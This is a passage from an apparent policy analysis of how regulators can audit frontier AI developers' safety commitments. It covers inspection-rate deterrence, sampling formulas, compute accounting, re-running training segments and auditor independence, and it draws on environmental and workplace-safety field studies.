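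*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends this approach to many claimants at once. The auditor announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim, and the claimants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. In the paper's simulations, an auditor following the best policies rarely audits the least valuable claims, and audits less as penalties rise. Under fairly mild assumptions about penalties, an auditor that adjusts its rates after seeing the claims does no better than one that fixes them beforehand, which is another argument for commitment.

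Their most useful result for a regulator with a fixed budget is that below a certain number of audits, no way of allocating them can rule out an outcome in which every company lies. Suppose 200 separate companies can each claim a benefit worth $40 million, a false claim carries a $600 million penalty, and audits are always accurate. If every company claims the benefit and the regulator has 13 audits, each company faces a 6.5% chance of an audit. The expected penalty for lying is then $39 million, so lying pays. With 14 audits, the chance is 7% and the expected penalty is $42 million, so lying doesn't pay. Because each additional false claim lowers the other companies' risk of an audit, a small budget cut can do far more damage than its size suggests.

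The model assumes a very large number of small claimants and audits that catch every false claim. Frontier AI has few developers and error-prone audits, and Das and colleagues leave both cases as open problems. If audits caught only half the false claims, the same calculation would give 27 audits instead of 14.

### Targeting by past record

A regulator can also make a limited budget go further by inspecting companies with a bad record more often. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, used this idea to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are low. His regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. A firm caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one, where inspections are more frequent and fines heavier. It can return to the lenient group by passing an inspection,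 which gives it a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine.

To see how much this adds, suppose the hypothetical developer makes one major release a year. In the lenient group, the regulator inspects 5% of releases and only issues warnings. In the strict group, it inspects 10.5% and imposes the $600 million sanction, and one clean inspection returns the developer to the lenient group. The developer values next year's money at 90% of this year's. It will breach in the lenient group, where it risks little. If it complies in the strict group, the total extra cost of being there is

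40 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5) = $184 million.

The numerator is the yearly cost of complying. The denominator combines the discount rate with the chances of leaving the strict group and of returning to it. Leaving a year from now is worth 0.9 × 184 = $166 million, which a developer loses if an inspector catches it in a breach. At an inspection rate of 10.5%, the expected cost of a breach in the strict group is 0.105 × 0.5 × (600 + 166) = $40.2 million, just enough to deter one. With the sanction alone, deterrence would require an inspection rate of 13.3%.

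Over time, the developer spends about 19% of its years in the strict group, and the regulator inspects about 6% of releases overall. The same number of inspections spread evenly would deter nothing, since the expected sanction would be only $18 million. Targeting therefore raises compliance from zero to 19%. That may be good enough for routine pollution, where total emissions matter most, but the developer still skips the biological test in about four years out of five. For severe risks, a regulator should inspect all developers, even those with good records, at least at the deterrent rate, and inspect those with bad records more often.

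In a laboratory experiment by Cason and Gangadharan (2006), participants moved between two such groups. Their compliance did not change as sharply as Harrington's model predicts, and a simple model of imperfect rationality explained the difference.

### Random, risk-based and mixed selection

Random selection gives every release a known chance of inspection and produces an unbiased estimate of how common breaches are. Its weakness is that it requires many inspections. Giving each of the developer's 200 releases a 13.3% chance of inspection would take about 27 inspections a year, most of them on minor updates.

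Suppose only 20 releases are major, with a gain of $40 million from each breach, and the other 180 are minor, with a gain of $4 million. The deterrent rate for minor releases is then 1.33%. The regulator needs to inspect an average of 2.7 major releases and 2.4 minor ones, about five in total, so risk-based selection cuts the workload by four-fifths.

Going further and spending all five inspections on the major releases would be a mistake. The developer could then breach on every minor release without risk, for a total gain of $720 million. The regulator would also stop learning about minor releases, so if it was wrong about which ones are risky, it would never discover the error from its own data.

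The mixed design is still vulnerable because the developer labels the releases. If it calls a major release minor, it gains $40 million from a breach and faces an expected sanction of only 0.0133 × 0.5 × $600 million = $4 million. The regulator could quickly check the labels on a much larger random sample of releases, for instance by comparing each model's benchmark scores before and after the update. This costs far less than a full inspection, and the regulator can move any release that fails the check into the major group.

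The choice of what to inspect also matters when a developer runs several models behind one product. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator that sees only a service's outputs can set terms that attract compliant providers and keep non-compliant ones out. They prove that this requires, among other things, that any random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant. A list of separate requirements often fails this condition. Suppose a service must score above 0.6 on each of two tests. One model scores 0.9 and 0.4, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9, so each fails one test. A provider that sends half its requests to each model averages 0.65 on both tests and passes. An inspector who draws individual models from the developer's records would see both failures.

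### Publishing the rate and hiding the dates

Commitment requires the regulator to publish something about its plans, and two studies help show how much. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models the auditing of machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to do it badly. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run.

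Announcing the number of tests in advance always makes the auditor better off in this model, but the auditor's payoff combines compliance with income from fines, minus the cost of testing. If the auditor cares enough about fines and testing costs, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company unlearns less thoroughly. Committing to a testing rate therefore helps the public only if the regulator chooses a rate that achieves compliance. In some cases in the model, the auditor should test less as deletion requests increase, because the company unlearns so poorly that its breaches become easier to find.

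In simulations, announced auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% compared with a risk-based method that ignores how the company will respond. A regulator should give that figure little weight, because the payoff includes fines and the experiments used a model with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. The comparison still suggests that a risk score based on past behaviour will mislead an inspector if companies change their behaviour in response to it.

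In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated companies that report a compliance measure over twelve rounds, and tested several ways of misreporting it against several monitoring designs. Every design failed against a company that knew the audit schedule and behaved well only on the scheduled dates. A random schedule also failed when the auditor published the dates. When the auditor kept the dates private, a random schedule caught the misreporting in every run, although the simulated companies could then only misreport constantly or guess the dates.

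Another design required a minimum amount of evidence behind each report. This caught companies that had thinned out their data, but it would also flag a company that honestly had little data. A further design audited more often after a suspicious result, which reduced unchecked misreporting, but the extra audits never started if the company looked clean on the known dates. All the data are simulated, and the companies follow fixed rules instead of weighing gains against penalties, so the results show gaps in monitoring designs but not how often real companies would exploit them.

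Together, the two papers support announcing the inspection rate and keeping the dates secret until afterwards. The regulator could leave a sealed copy of the draw with a court or another agency at the start of the year. Opening it at the end of the year would let outsiders confirm that the regulator had kept its promise.

### What happened when regulators randomised inspections

Field studies can test these models. California's workplace safety agency has long chosen some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Over the next four years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The study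 detected no effect on jobs, sales or business survival.

Because the inspected workplaces were chosen at random, this is good evidence that inspections themselves improve safety. It does not measure how much the inspection rate deters violations, since the workplaces in the comparison group could also have been selected. Part of the benefit may have come from inspectors pointing out hazards that managers had missed, an effect that the deterrence condition leaves out.

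*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat on a sample of 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections for about half of the plants, assigning the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. The regulator reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and the random inspections found fewer of these than the inspections it chose itself. The researchers used the experiment to model how the regulator targets its visits. They estimated that half the plants would normally receive less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much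 as the same number of random ones would have. The regulator's information about pollution was still poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

The two studies are compatible. In California, the random visits went to industries already known to be dangerous, so the programme was partly risk-based. In Gujarat, an inspection that found a moderate breach rarely led to a serious penalty, so doubling q did little to raise q × d × S. The Gujarat result strongly supports letting experienced inspectors choose many of their targets. It is a weaker argument against keeping a minimum of random inspections, because plants that expect almost no visits have little reason to comply.

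### Applying this to a dozen large developers

Both field studies covered hundreds of sites, whereas METR counted only twelve companies with published safety frameworks. If a regulator randomly selected whole companies at a rate of 13.3%, it would inspect one or two a year, and a typical developer would wait more than seven years for an inspection. When risks are this serious, a good industry average offers little reassurance if the worst company goes uninspected for that long.

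A regulator can avoid this by inspecting every developer every year and randomly choosing which of its releases, claims and dates to check. The hypothetical developer alone makes 200 release decisions, which is enough for random selection to work. Inspectors can also make extra visits at their discretion after an incident or an unexplained change to a framework. With so few companies, they can learn much more about each one than the Gujarat regulator knew about its plants.

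Inspection dates are harder to keep secret, because a developer that has to arrange access for an inspector knows roughly when the inspector is coming. The regulator can get around this for records by choosing dates in the past. An inspector who asks in December for the logs of a release in May gives the developer no chance to behave well just for the inspection, provided that the developer had to store those logs in May in a form it cannot alter. Conditions that leave no reliable record, such as who could walk into a server room, still require unannounced visits.

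AI developers' records are also less informative than those of Harrington's firms. Most frontier developers have only a few years of commitments, and outsiders have examined only a small part of that history. A clean record may mean only that nobody has looked for violations, so a new regulator has little basis for placing any developer in a lenient group.

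## How many records to sample and what a clean sample shows

Suppose that 10 of the hypothetical developer's 200 release decisions breached its safety framework, for instance because nobody ran the biological test. An inspector who draws 20 decisions at random and reads the records behind them will find at least one breach about 66% of the time. Drawing 50 raises that to about 95%. But if only one decision breached the framework, an inspector who draws 50 will find it just 25% of the time.

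These percentages are values of d, the detection probability in the deterrence condition. The earlier example assumed that d was one half. To reach that, the inspector has to read 14 records if ten decisions breached the framework, and 100 if one did.

### The formulas

Let N be the number of records on the list, D the number that contain a breach and n the number the inspector draws. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − D, n) of them avoid every breach, so the probability of finding at least one is

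1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).

This is sampling without replacement, in which the inspector never draws the same record twice. If each record goes back into the pool, every draw misses with probability 1 − p, where p = D/N is the breach rate. The probability of finding at least one breach is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 20 draws and ten breaches, this simpler formula gives 64% instead of 66%. The gap shrinks as the list grows.

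The simpler formula also gives a rule of thumb that an inspector needs about 3/p records for a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. For that chance, the probability of missing every breach, (1 − p)ⁿ, must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and the denominator is about −p when p is small. By this rule, a breach rate of 5% calls for 60 records, and a rate of 1% calls for 300.

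| Breaches among 200 decisions | Found by drawing 20 | Found by drawing 50 | Found by drawing 100 | Draws needed for 95% | Rule of thumb, 3/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 95% | 99.9% | 51 | 60 |
| 5 | 41% | 77% | 97% | 90 | 120 |
| 2 | 19% | 44% | 75% | 155 | 300 |
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 190 | 600 |

The rule overstates how many records an inspector needs to read when the list is short, because each record read leaves fewer places where a breach could be. For a single breach in a list of 200 records, it gives a sample size of 600, but the correct number is 190.

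The same arithmetic shows how many breaches could remain after a clean sample. If the inspector draws 20 of the 200 decisions and finds no breaches, there could still be as many as 26 among the 200. If the inspector draws 50 and finds none, there could still be as many as ten. In either case, if there were more breaches than that, the sample would be clean less than 5% of the time.

The probability that the developer broke its promise also depends on what the inspector believed before sampling, so it is not the same as that 5%. Suppose the inspector thought no breaches and ten breaches were equally likely. A clean sample of 50 then raises the probability of full compliance from 50% to 95%. If the two possibilities were instead no breaches and one breach, the same sample would raise it only to 57%.

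All these figures depend on inspectors recognising every breach whose record they read. If they overlook half of those breaches, inspectors who sample 50 records when there are ten breaches will find at least one 74% of the time instead of 95%. Reading 25 records without error would do just as well.

### When a single breach matters

Random sampling is good at finding repeated violations. If a team regularly skips a test, many records will show it, and the inspector needs to draw only one of them. A catastrophic breach may happen only once in several years, so a sample small enough to be practical will probably miss it.

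In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that AI chips carry a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how the chip was used. They suggest that inspectors test one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests have a 63% chance of catching at least one. By the same formula, the chance is 9.5% for 100 devices and 0.1% for a single device. Sampling therefore offers some protection against a large secret training run, which would need many compromised chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and sampling offers almost no protection against that. Their scheme therefore also has every processor tested by someone other than its manufacturer.

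Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by deciding first how much missing material would matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough that someone might be able to build a bomb. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kilogram each. A thief who empties cans has to empty eight to get that much. Any given can escapes the inspector's draw with probability 1 − n/N, and all D empty cans must escape for the theft to go unnoticed. If β is the acceptable chance of missing it, then

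n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)).

With N = 200, D = 8 and β = 0.1, the inspector has to check about 50 cans.

The thief could instead take 40 grams from every can. Every can the inspector draws would then be short, but only by 4%, which a quick scan may not detect. Inspectors therefore check many cans quickly to find empty ones and measure a few precisely to find small shortfalls. Inspectors of AI developers likewise need to catch both a developer that skips a few tests and one that does every test slightly badly.

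A regulator can apply the formula to safety commitments by deciding how many breaches of each kind it could tolerate missing. It might tolerate missing ten cases of late paperwork, but not a single release of a model that can help make a biological weapon. For such releases, D = 1 and the formula becomes n = N × (1 − β). A 90% chance of detection then requires checking 180 of the 200 decisions, so the regulator may as well check all of them.

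### Dividing the sample by risk

A full check is feasible if the regulator limits it to the releases where a breach could be catastrophic. In a stratified sample, the inspector divides the list into groups and draws from each one separately. The hypothetical developer makes 20 major releases and 180 minor ones. An inspector who can read 50 records can check all 20 major releases and draw 30 of the minor ones.

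A single breach in a major release is now certain to be in the sample, compared with a 25% chance in a simple draw of 50. A single breach in a minor release has a 17% chance. If all ten breaches were in minor releases, the inspector would find at least one 85% of the time instead of 95%. That seems a good trade as long as the releases are labeled honestly, so the inspector also has to check a sample of the labels.

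A risk-weighted sample extends this by giving each record its own chance of selection, perhaps based on how much the model's capability rose or how quickly managers approved the release. Every record needs some chance, however small, so that no breach is certain to escape review.

When some records are more likely to be sampled than others, the breach rate in the sample can misrepresent the overall rate. Suppose the inspector checks all 20 major releases and 30 of the 180 minor ones, and finds four breaches among the major releases and one among the minor ones. That is five breaches in 50 records, or 10%. But only one in six minor releases was checked, so the one breach found there represents about six. The better estimate is 4 + 6 = 10 breaches in 200 decisions, or 5%, which is half the unweighted rate.

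### How many failures to accept

An inspector also has to decide in advance how many failures a sample may contain before the developer fails. Under a strict rule, the developer fails if any sampled record is missing. Suppose an honest developer ran every test but lost two of its 200 logs. A sample of 50 would include at least one missing log 44% of the time, and the developer would fail. If the rule allowed one failure, the honest developer would fail only 6% of the time. But a developer with ten real breaches would then fail 76% of the time instead of 95%.

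A better rule lets the inspector accept a few missing logs if other evidence, such as billing records, shows that the tests took place. It does not let the inspector accept any release for which nobody ran the test.

China has written acceptance thresholds into a national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard, providers must sample each proposed source of training data before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must sample again after collection and apply the same limit. At least 90% of the sampled content that a model generates must be free of 31 listed risks.

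The standard is stricter about data annotation, where people label training examples. If a manual sample from a batch labelled for ordinary tasks contains illegal content, the provider must discard the whole batch. For labels meant to make the model safer, a reviewer must approve every item.

Tech Jack Solutions, in a summary of the standard's assessment criteria, gives these sample sizes:

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
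|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | Not stated here |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% |
| Model answers | 1,000 test questions | 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | 95% |

These sizes are second-hand, so a provider should check them against the standard's appendix on assessment methods. The Chinese original, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels that appendix as reference material but makes the 90% pass rate a requirement in the main text.

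A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough for a 90% pass mark. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% passes about 3% of the time, and one whose true rate is 92% fails less than 1% of the time. A sample of 4,000 items would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects one item in 1,333. In a dataset of a billion documents, a problem that rare would affect about 750,000 of them.

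The thresholds are better suited to controlling objectionable content than to preventing catastrophes. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, but even one would be too many if it gave instructions for a biological weapon.

Another weakness is the assessment's lack of independence. The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. A model trained on the assessment questions may pass because it has learned the answers, so a regulator should draw at least some questions from a bank the provider has never seen. CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition and rapid model updates in China's AI industry.

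### Sampling what staff understand

Sampling can also test whether a developer's staff understand the systems they are building. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that human approval of such work means little if the approvers cannot explain it.

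They propose that independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the staff responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The staff must answer without AI help and get too little notice to learn the material beforehand. If they fail, the developer must hold back any release that depends on the work until the staff can show that they understand it.

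The proposed number of audits comes from the simpler detection formula. If staff would fail on 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same confidence takes 44 audits at a failure rate of 10% and 90 at 5%. Bodkin and colleagues call 17 audits a modest quarterly budget. At a 5% failure rate, 17 audits a quarter would have only a 58% chance of finding a failure in one quarter, but a 97% chance over a year if the rate stays the same.

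These figures assume random selection and independent failures. Auditors could easily break the second assumption. Learning how a team works takes weeks, so they might pick two of a developer's four teams and take all 17 contributions from those. If the failures are all in one team, the auditors have a 50% chance of missing that team. They can avoid this by drawing a few contributions from every team.

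Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to use warning signs, especially when failures are rare. One possible sign is a fall in how much people comment on code before accepting it. In their study of open-source projects from 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code fell to 36% of their early 2024 level by June 2026. But the rate also fell, to 46%, for changes with no detected AI use, so AI assistance cannot be the whole explanation. The measure can help auditors decide where to look, but it does not show that anyone failed to understand the code.

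Auditors may drop a contribution they picked because of a warning sign if their preparation resolves the concern, but they must go ahead with every audit selected at random. Otherwise they could drop the awkward cases, and the detection probabilities would no longer hold. No developer has yet tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading criteria need testing. They also accept that auditors could miss a covert research project, because it would not appear among the contributions the auditors sample from.

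### Finding what the developer left off the list

The same gap affects every sample from a developer's own list. Suppose the hypothetical developer made 205 release decisions and listed 200, leaving out five on purpose. An inspector who reads all 200 records will find none of the five. The detection formulas apply only to records on the list, so a larger sample does not help find the omitted ones.

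The inspector has to work in the other direction, starting from evidence someone else holds and checking whether it matches an entry on the list. Model names in users' software, cloud invoices and logs from the systems that answer users' requests can all serve as starting points. If one of these sources covered all 205 decisions, tracing a random 50 back to the list would have a 76% chance of revealing at least one omission. Using software to match every entry would be better, and probably cheaper.

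Even an incomplete outside source can give a rough estimate of how many release decisions are missing from a developer's list. Suppose the developer lists 200 decisions, and the outside source shows 100, of which 95 are on the list. If the list covers the same share of all decisions, there were about 200 / 0.95 = 211 in total, so about 11 are missing. The estimate will be too low if the developer also kept its hidden releases out of the outside source.

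#### Logs

A hash chain makes logs hard to alter because each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The chain protects entries only after they are written. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) used a hash chain and replayed every recorded step in a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It warns that an intact chain and an exact replay do not establish that the claimed training process produced the record, or that the logging program recorded events truthfully. Inspectors should therefore prefer logs from several systems under different managers, with fingerprints that the developer deposited with an outsider when the entries were written.

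#### Compute records

Training runs are harder to keep out of the records because they occupy chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how compute accounting can expose hidden runs in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, an inspector checks that the register is accurate, and the two sides then work out whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a prohibited run.

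Consider a data centre with 10,000 chips that run for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, but real workloads use only part of that capacity. The developer declares work totalling 9 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation, this would take 6.25 million chip-hours and leave 13% of the available chip-hours unexplained. If the developer's engineers can reach 50%, it would take only 5 million and leave 31% unexplained, which is enough for a hidden run of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

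The result therefore depends heavily on utilisation, which the developer knows better than the inspector. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%. They advise inspectors to assume a high value, so that a developer cannot hide other work by running its declared work slowly. Inspectors could also estimate operations from the chips' power use, or check whether power use over time fits the declared work. A developer might try to fill the gap by declaring the same job twice or adding pointless calculations to its code, so inspectors have to check some of the declared work as well as add it up.

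#### Whistleblowers

People can reveal an omission that left no usable record. If 20 employees know about a hidden release, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure may be much lower because colleagues share loyalties and fears, but legal protection can raise it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are. Whistleblowing is least likely to expose a very small team with its own computing budget, but the compute records may still do so.

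### Re-running parts of a training run

Some claims concern a process too large for an inspector to watch or repeat in full. For example, a developer may say that it trained a model by a stated method on a certain dataset, with dangerous biological material removed. Repeating the training could cost as much as the original. The inspector can instead repeat a few randomly chosen segments and check whether the results match the developer's records.

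In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) set out a typical procedure, designed for scientists who check each other's models:

1. Before the run, the developer fixes the data, the model's design and the training procedure in writing.
2. During the run, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Each one contains the model's weights and everything else needed to resume training from that point, including the order of the data.
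3. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer computes one fingerprint that covers all the new checkpoints and deposits it in a public record. It can no longer change a checkpoint without detection.
4. The inspector draws segments at random, using a random number that did not exist when the developer made the deposit.
5. For each segment, the inspector checks the files against the fingerprint, loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the resulting weights with those the developer saved.

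If a developer fabricated a share s of the segments and the inspector checks k of them, the probability of drawing a fabricated one is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If 10% of the run is fabricated, checking 29 segments gives a 95% chance of detection, however long the run was. In a run of 10,000 segments, the inspector would repeat 0.3% of the training. But if the developer slipped forbidden data into only one segment, the chance of drawing it is also 0.3%.

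The choice of records to sample has to stay secret until the developer has committed the records of the whole run. Otherwise, a developer that knows how many draws to expect can cheat safely after the last one, as it could after a regulator's final visit of the year.

#### Telling cheating from rounding

An honest repeat of a training run does not give exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers, and different chips add them in different orders, so small differences build up. The inspector needs a tolerance that accepts these differences without leaving room for a developer to cheat.

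Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set the tolerance by repeating honest training on different chips and measuring how much the gradients vary. A gradient specifies how a training step should change each weight. Their system caught every shortcut they tried, such as skipping data or using lower-precision arithmetic. In their tests, an attacker who knew the tolerance and stayed within it could not change the model's behaviour as intended. An older method, which compares the overall distance between weights, failed to stop some of these attacks.

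If an honest segment has a one in 200 chance of failing the comparison, a check of 50 segments will produce at least one false alarm 22% of the time. A failed segment should therefore be repeated a second time, on other hardware, before anyone accuses the developer.

#### Faking a history that passes

A developer might also invent a training history in which every segment can be repeated. Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into asking whether the declared work produces the claimed results and asking whether the developer could have produced a convincing record without doing that work. Re-running segments answers only the first question.

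A developer could fake a training history by joining segments from different training runs. Each segment reproduces correctly when rerun, and the only discrepancy is at the join, which a random sample will probably miss. The remedy is to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A developer could also write "training" code that loads finished weights hidden in the data, so inspectors have to read the code as well as run it.

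Requiring a random starting point and a random data order, both of which the inspector can verify, makes many other fakes difficult. This does not work when the model generates its training data as it learns, because nobody can shuffle data before it exists. Baker and colleagues found only limited experimental tests of these defences and could not say which combination would be enough.

#### What inspectors need and what they have

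To re-run a segment, an inspector needs the code, data, checkpoints and suitable chips in a place where neither side can steal or tamper with anything. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". In 2024 they judged that most of the methods they reviewed, including this one, needed years of research before use. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed trusted computing clusters and better defences against faked histories among the unsolved problems.

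By late 2026, researchers had working prototypes, but only for small models or limited settings:

| Scheme | What the researchers tested | Reported cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining | The inspector trains a complete reference model |
| Su and colleagues | Further training of existing language, image and diffusion models | 14.3% more computation in one language-model test | The customer, not the trainer, specifies the training |
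| Liu and Sharma | Language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A sealed program has to resist tampering on the trainer's own machines |

The last scheme, from *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and repeats a random selection of steps while the run continues. An inspector with access to the model and its training data can then check whether a particular document was used. This would suit a developer that promised to exclude biological material. But the scheme's speed depends on the assumption that a developer with full control of its computers cannot extract or alter the sealed program. A regulator should want hostile experts to test that assumption before relying on the scheme.

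The overheads in the table are not directly comparable. Most of the overhead that Nguyen and colleagues report comes from the reference model, which the inspector uses for a separate statistical test, but repeating the sampled segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. Su and colleagues leave out the one-off work of setting the tolerance, and their scheme assumes that a customer has hired an outside company to do the training. A regulator is in a weaker position than that customer because the developer writes the description that the inspector checks the run against.

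Frontier models are far larger than any in these experiments, so regulators cannot yet rely on the method to confirm how a developer trained one. It is more practical to re-run a random sample of a model's responses, as Baker and colleagues propose. They think inspectors can control the effects of hardware in this case using few resources. If someone had invented 5% of the answers in the log of a biological test, an inspector who re-ran 60 randomly chosen answers from the log with the same model and settings would have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one invented answer.

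## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

A well-drawn sample is of little use if the auditor has a reason to overlook what is in the records. A regulator therefore has to decide who audits the records, who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor's work. It has four main options.

| Auditor | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the full report | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own staff | The regulator | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | The regulator | Developers cannot dismiss them, and they can hold security clearances |
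| Experts the regulator appoints | The regulator | The regulator, which may recover the cost | The regulator, and usually the developer | They bring in scarce skills without giving the developer the choice |
| Auditors the developer hires | The developer | The developer | The developer, which influences what others see | They are quick to arrange and can build up knowledge of one company |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer, and the government if the licence requires it | Competition might produce better tests |

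The EU AI Act provides for the second option, but the American arrangements of late 2026 mostly follow the third. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

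Developers can also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that reports to the board and is staffed by employees, outside specialists or both. Using employees lowers the risk of leaks but raises more doubts about independence. Such a department could find problems early and keep records in order for an inspector, but a regulator would still need someone the company does not employ.

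### What auditors reported when plants hired them

The best evidence on how much payment and selection matter also comes from Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they hire and pay. Auditors must be recertified every two years, can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

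Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years, alongside their experiment with extra inspections. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
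3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also made back-checks at plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

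The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that estimate, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

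### Which of the changes would work for AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some evidence on the bonus, since reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this was not a randomised comparison. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but faces no back-checks can keep the extra money without auditing any better, and one who faces back-checks but is still chosen by the plants can profit from a reputation for leniency.

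#### Central payment

The central fund is the simplest part to copy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for each of the largest. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so one company's contribution could pay for at least several a year.

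The proposal also includes rotation, eligibility rules and a protected channel for assessors to report interference. Its only provision for repeating assessors' work is a reference to the "four-eyes principle", the rule that a second person should review important decisions. The companies would provide most of the money and the industry's association would help set up the fund, so a regulator would want a say in who runs it.

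#### Random assignment

Suppose four auditors are qualified to examine twelve developers, and one auditor is lenient. If developers choose their auditors, the lenient one can get as many clients as it can handle. Random assignment gives it three developers on average, and no developer can count on being one of them.

But an auditor needs longer to learn a frontier AI developer's systems than an engineer needs to learn a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex settings. A three-year term would let the auditor use what it has learned, and the developer would still have no influence over the choice of the next auditor. The draw would have to exclude auditors with other business interests in the developer, which could leave very few candidates.

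#### Back-checks

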